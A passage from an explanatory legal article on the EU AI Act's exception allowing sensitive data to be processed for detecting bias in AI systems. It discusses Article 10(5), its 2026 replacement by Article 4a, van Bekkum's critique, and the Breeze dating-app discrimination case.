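| A | 600 | 400 | High |
| B | 400 | 3,600 | Low |

The system gives a high score to 600 of the 1,000 minority students (60%) and to 400 of the 4,000 others (10%). The agency can calculate these rates from the totals alone. If its staff then choose which of the high-scoring students to visit, the table will not show any bias in their choices, so the office would need to count the visits too.

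The method works because the system is simple. Four types of education, five age groups and eight distance bands make 160 combinations, so the 5,000 students in the example would average about 31 per combination. A system with 20 yes-or-no attributes has more than a million combinations. Most students would be alone in theirs, and the table would effectively list individual students' ethnicities. For such a system, the statistics office itself would have to match each student's score with that student's ethnicity and give the agency only the overall rates. The agency would still not have to hold the data, but it would depend on the office each time it wanted to retest the system after a change.

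## How legislators responded and how van Bekkum judges the result

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exception for equality monitoring. An organisation may use data on ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. It may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and it must stop using someone's data if that person objects in writing. The exception does not mention AI, but it is broad enough to let an employer use such data to test a hiring system.

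The exception that the EU enacted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, was much narrower.

### Article 10(5)

The AI Act has special rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers of these systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures against those biases. Article 10(5) allowed providers to process sensitive data for this work as far as "strictly necessary". It relied on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest.

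A provider had to meet six further conditions, which correspond fairly closely to the dangers that critics of data collection describe:

| Condition | What the provider must do | Main danger it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Needless collection |
| (b) | Limit re-use by technical means, and apply state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Function creep and leaks |
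| (c) | Control and document who has access, and bind those people to confidentiality | Curious or careless employees |
| (d) | Keep the data from all other parties | Spread to other organisations |
| (e) | Delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Databases that outlive their purpose |
| (f) | Record why sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do | Fairness as a pretext |

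The European Parliament added several of these safeguards. Shortly before the Act's adoption, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum concluded in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* that lawmakers had "considerably improved" the European Commission's first draft.

The conditions offer less protection against the state. A company probably could not refuse a lawful police demand by citing condition (d). Deletion is the better safeguard because the police cannot seize data that no longer exist.

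### Strict necessity and the legal ground

Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the case law of the EU Court of Justice. A measure meets this standard only if no less intrusive one would work and its purpose is precisely defined. A provider therefore has to work out in advance which biases it is looking for, how finding them could prevent discrimination, and why its method needs sensitive data. An employer that develops its own hiring system could probably justify a test for disadvantage to one ethnic group, but it could hardly justify recording every applicant's ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation just in case.

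Van Bekkum expects providers to struggle with this standard. It also risks being circular, because a provider can justify a test most easily if it already has evidence of bias, and it may need the test to get that evidence. However, Article 10 refers to "possible" biases, so a regulator shouldn't demand proof of bias beforehand.

The provider also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data. Van Bekkum considers four:

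- Consent has the usual problems.
- The ground for tasks in the public interest was meant mainly for public bodies, and it is unclear whether a private company can use it.
- A company's legitimate interest could include protecting people from discrimination, but the company must inform people and let them object, which could distort the sample.
- A legal obligation is the most plausible ground, because the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias. Banks rely on the same ground when the law requires them to look for fraud.

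### Three limits

Van Bekkum mainly criticises Article 10(5) for leaving out deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. This does not matter if a company builds the system it uses, because it is then both provider and deployer. But if a Dutch employer rents a hiring system from a Greek developer, only the developer may process sensitive data, although the employer knows the applicants and the developer knows little about them. The meaning of "ethnicity", for example, differs between countries.

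Some companies fall between deployer and provider, such as an insurer that fine-tunes a large AI firm's system on its own customers' data. A deployer becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Van Bekkum writes that the Act does not define the term, which is incorrect, but he is right that an insurer may find it hard to tell whether its fine-tuning qualifies.

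The second limit is that the exception covered only biases in the datasets used for development. Bias can also come from the design of the algorithm or from the setting in which people use it. Van Bekkum thinks legislators chose this limit deliberately, to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, since Article 10(5) refers to bias "in relation to the high-risk AI systems". But the article ties this to the duty to examine datasets, so his narrower reading seems better. On that reading, a provider could look for bias in its test data but could not check whom an employer selected with the finished system.

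The Act does not define "bias" or specify which biases a provider must remove. Van Bekkum points out that the word could cover a software error that distorted the result of a state election in Germany. He sees some sense in a general duty, because the biases that matter depend on context, but he worries that smaller providers won't know what to look for. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations for a standard that includes procedures for detecting bias and discrimination through proxies.

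### The Breeze case

A Dutch dating app, Breeze, shows how these limits work in practice. It offers users only a handful of profiles a day, and two people who like each other go straight to arranging a date. In a survey, users complained that their suggested matches were not ethnically diverse enough. Breeze suspected its algorithm was the cause and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether the company was allowed to change it.

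Breeze's algorithm estimates how likely two people are to like each other, based on their profile texts and past likes, and favours pairs with a high chance. It has no access to users' ethnicity or photos. But most users are white, and if they tend to prefer white partners, non-white users have a lower chance of a match and the algorithm shows them less often. In September 2023 the Institute, whose decisions are advisory, found that this was indirect discrimination. Because Breeze had offered no justification, the Institute decided that the company was both allowed and required to correct the algorithm. It added that this would not be positive discrimination, because it would only put non-white users in a more equal position.

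The Institute reached this conclusion without a bias test, accepting Breeze's assumptions about what users prefer and how the algorithm responds. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024), in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, note that neither party cited research on users' preferences, although some studies of online dating support Breeze's assumption about them. They also think that Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm, in which case it would not have broken the law. The Institute told Breeze to correct a bias that nobody had measured, and the GDPR was an obstacle to measuring it.

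Breeze has less power over its users than an employer has over applicants, so the users' consent might be valid, but refusals could again distort the sample. The AI Act's exception did not apply to Breeze, because dating apps are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum adds that Breeze might have fallen outside the exception even if they were, because the solution might not involve correcting a dataset. The bias may come from the user base or the algorithm, so Breeze might instead need to advertise to under-represented groups or choose profiles differently.

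De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss one remedy that requires no sensitive data. Breeze could make every recommendation mutual, so that if it shows Anna to Ben, it also shows Ben to Anna. Someone who sees ten profiles then appears to just those ten people, which limits how much attention the most popular users get. But the algorithm might still find no suitable matches for the least popular users. Breeze also could not check whether the change had helped non-white users unless it knew which users were non-white.

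Even with the data, Breeze would have to decide what to measure. The Institute accepts that users have preferences but forbids the app to amplify them. Suppose, as an invented example, that users like 50% of the white profiles they see and 40% of the non-white ones. An algorithm that always picks the profiles most likely to be liked could show only white people, which would clearly amplify the preference. If it instead gave non-white profiles four-fifths of the exposure of white ones, it would only reproduce the preference, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it unclear whether the Institute would allow that. Breeze would find a bias in this second case if it tested for equal average exposure, but not if its test allowed for users' preferences.

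Exposure can also differ for harmless reasons. If members of one group find a partner after a single date and leave the app, the algorithm will show them less often than people who keep dating. Comparing equally active users might be fairer, but each additional factor divides users into smaller groups and makes the test less reliable. Permission to collect ethnicity data does not resolve this problem, which is an example of van Bekkum's third limit.

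### Praise from a neutral scholar

Van Bekkum criticises these limits, but in the same paper he writes that the exception "should be applauded". He calls it one of the first attempts by a legislator anywhere to balance data protection and non-discrimination in de-biasing AI. Two years earlier, he had declined to say whether there should be an exception.

The two positions are compatible if he is praising legislators for making a choice that he thinks is theirs to make, and not necessarily for what they chose. In the June 2025 slides, he still asked "Is it worth it?", and he and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that Article 10(5) "raises questions about balancing act".

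Van Bekkum thinks the limits make the exception less useful but also protect people, because fewer parties can hold the data and nobody can keep it indefinitely for monitoring. In their article on the Act, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum suggest that the arguments against an exception may justify its narrow scope. His list of limits should therefore not be read as a call to remove them.

The third limit differs because van Bekkum wants the law to tell insurers which biases justify collecting sensitive data. His thesis opens with Dutch car insurers, which in some cases charged residents of house numbers 11A and 11B different prices. In 2022 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found that people could pay up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and gender with the same car.

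An insurer that examines such prices will find many differences, most of which probably have nothing to do with a protected characteristic. It could use a list to decide which ones to investigate with sensitive data. Ethnicity, which EU law already protects in insurance, is the obvious candidate for the list. Insurers would also find it harder to use fairness as a pretext for collecting data, since they could not collect data on religion if religious bias was not on the list. But the list could omit a group that insurers disadvantage.

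When van Bekkum defended the thesis in May 2026, such a list would have been of little use to car insurers without a wider exception. The AI Act's high-risk category for insurance covers only life and health insurance, so Article 10(5) did not apply to car insurers.

### The exception since July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that provision was due to apply.

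The replacement, Article 4a, keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Strict necessity and the six conditions apply to all of them. The legislators reasoned that deployers can also cause harmful biases, and that such biases can occur in systems that are not high-risk.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have dropped the strict necessity standard, requiring only that the processing be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported a wider exception in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might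 harm people, and that undetected bias may pose a wider risk than the processing itself. But they wanted the strict necessity standard back, and legislators restored it.

They had less success in asking legislators to limit the exception, outside high-risk systems, to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final text requires that the bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not separately require that the risk be serious. They also asked for specific examples of systems that are not high-risk but need testing for bias. The legislators gave one example, tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.

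Organisations can already use Article 4a, but the duty to examine datasets for bias comes later. It starts on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they are part of. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Deployers and providers of other systems have no such duty, since Article 4a explicitly creates none for them.

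### What is left of the three limits

The amendment removes the first limit, so the Dutch employer that rents a Greek hiring system may now test it on its own applicants. Condition (d) still prevents the employer from sending the applicants' sensitive data to the developer. The employer could report that the system selects 10% of one group and 5% of another, but the developer would need its own data to find and correct the cause.

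The second limit no longer applies to deployers or to systems that are not high-risk, because the new permission for them does not mention datasets. It still applies to providers of high-risk systems, whose permission refers to the duty to examine datasets. The provider of a hiring system therefore has less freedom to look for bias than the employer that uses it. A company that both provides and uses a system can presumably rely on its role as deployer. Neither permission allows a permanent database, because condition (e) still requires deletion.

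The third limit largely remains. The new text describes biases by their possible effects but does not specify which ones to look for, so insurers still lack the list that van Bekkum proposes.

Breeze is now covered. It develops and runs an AI system that is not high-risk, and the Institute has already found that the system discriminates indirectly. But Breeze still needs a legal ground. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation to test the most plausible ground, and Breeze has no such obligation. It could argue that equality law obliges it to remove the bias, but that law forbids discrimination without requiring a test. Legitimate interest seems the best remaining option, but users can object or not answer, so the sample could be as unrepresentative as it would be with consent.

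The EDPB and EDPS had warned that the wording for deployers and other systems left the legal basis uncertain, and asked the legislators to state clearly whether they meant to impose a duty. The legislators clarified that they did not, which leaves these organisations without the legal basis van Bekkum prefers. Even providers of high-risk systems may have trouble relying on it before their duty begins, although the European Union intended Article 4a to let them prepare in advance.

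Van Bekkum's 2025 paper, slides and thesis all predate the final amendment, so they contain no judgement on it. His earlier reasoning gives grounds both for and against it. The amendment makes the exception much more useful but greatly increases the number of organisations that may hold sensitive data, a number he thought the old text was right to restrict. Balayn and Gürses's warning about surveillance of vulnerable groups is also stronger now that almost any organisation using AI can invoke the exception.

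Article 4a does little to encourage using a trusted third party, which could reduce that risk. It gives permission to providers and deployers but not to the third party, and condition (d) forbids them from letting "other parties" access the data. An employer might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but the text is unclear on this. An employer that wants an independent body to hold the data may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that builds its own database.
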